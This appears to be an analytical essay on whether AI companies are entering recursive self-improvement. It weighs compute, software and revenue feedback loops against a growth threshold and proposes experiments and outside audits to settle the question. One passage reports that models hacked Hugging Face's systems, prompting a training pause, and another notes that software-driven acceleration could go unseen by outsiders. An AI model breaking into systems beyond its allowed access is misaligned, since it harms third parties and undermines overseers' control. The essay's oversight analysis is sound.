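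A former company researcher said that people inside the labs had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out to be wrong. More sceptical participants answered that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. Company researchers themselves mentioned that people who already believe in fast progress often leave universities to join them. Academics face pressures too, and one participant said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked looking like a crackpot. Readers can therefore use where somebody works to help predict their view, but not to judge whether it is right.

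In 11 of the interviews, participants mentioned computing as a limit. In 15, they distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two participants thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Anthropic's later tests fit this expectation well. But Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so the numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews also predate most of the rise in Anthropic's figures.

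### What is improving itself

A model such as Claude doesn't improve itself in any strong sense. It finds improvements that people then check and use to train a different model. People also choose the problems, buy the chips and decide whether to go ahead. If we count only the model as the system being improved, most of the causes of its improvement lie outside it. On that view, the most relevant finding is that there is no level 5 work at Anthropic.

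The company as a whole produces better versions of its product and uses them in its research. To find out whether it could do this without outside help, we have to hold its staff and chips fixed, as Cunningham and colleagues do. We can roughly estimate how much difference that makes from their figures. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold. On their index, the extra compute adds about 10 points a year and the better software about 7. The total of 17 is slightly more than the 14 or 15 points that Epoch AI observes.

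If the supply of chips and staff stopped growing, progress would fall to less than half its present rate. It would then slow further unless each point raised research productivity enough to pass the threshold. Anyone who forecasts by extending the current trend is assuming that funding will continue.

The third possibility is to count customers, investors and suppliers as part of the system. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which buy more chips, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues think such effects are obviously already under way within individual companies. This financial loop adds to the research loop, so the two together can pass the threshold when neither does alone.

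By a rough calculation, if u is 9 per cent and r is 1, the research loop has a strength of a little under 0.6, short of the 1 needed. Spending on larger training runs would make up the difference if each additional point on the index raised the company's budget by between 6 and 7 per cent. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which works out at around 8 per cent per point.

That would put the combined loop slightly above the threshold, but there are good reasons to doubt it. The calculation assumes that the whole rise in revenue comes from better models, although companies also gain customers as more people learn to use existing models. Most of the money comes from investors, who are paying for what they expect models to do later and may change their minds. The calculation also assumes that a company can keep buying chips at the same price, which is reasonable for one company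 but not when all of them expand together. The steady rise in Epoch AI's index suggests that the combined loop is at most slightly above the threshold.

The company also faces a conflict between the two loops. In ten of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants pointed out that chips used to serve customers aren't available for research. Selling access to a model pays for future chips, while keeping it in-house speeds up research now. A company that expected fast gains from research would have a reason to sell less, if its investors were willing to wait.

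Each kind of acceleration would also look different from outside. A company whose software loop passed the threshold could speed up within months in its existing data centres, and outsiders might learn of it only from the next model. Acceleration through money would require more factories, power and buildings. It would be slower, because chip production has a long generation time, and easier to see and stop. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

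The companies can also interrupt the software loop themselves. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Chalmers's terms, such a decision is a defeater, and its effect on the pace of progress is not evidence of how strong the loop would otherwise have been.

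### What data would settle it

The most useful missing number is u. A company could measure it by randomly assigning some research teams its newest model and others an older one that scores ten points lower, with equal staff and chips. The teams with the newer model should get about 2.4 times as much research done if each point raises research output by 9 per cent, and four times as much if each point raises it by 15 per cent. Even a fairly noisy experiment could distinguish these results, as long as the researchers agreed beforehand how to judge the value of a finding.

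To estimate r, outsiders would need to know how fast software efficiency has grown since 2024 and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures. To test whether chips limit research, they suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. If doubling only the researchers would add very little, chips are already the bottleneck.

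Somebody also has to check the companies' own numbers. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its staff. These evaluators could have people regrade a sample of the tasks that Claude rated for Anthropic's index. They could also check whether any company's software kept improving at a rising percentage rate through a year in which the company added no chips or researchers, which would be the clearest evidence of recursive self-improvement.
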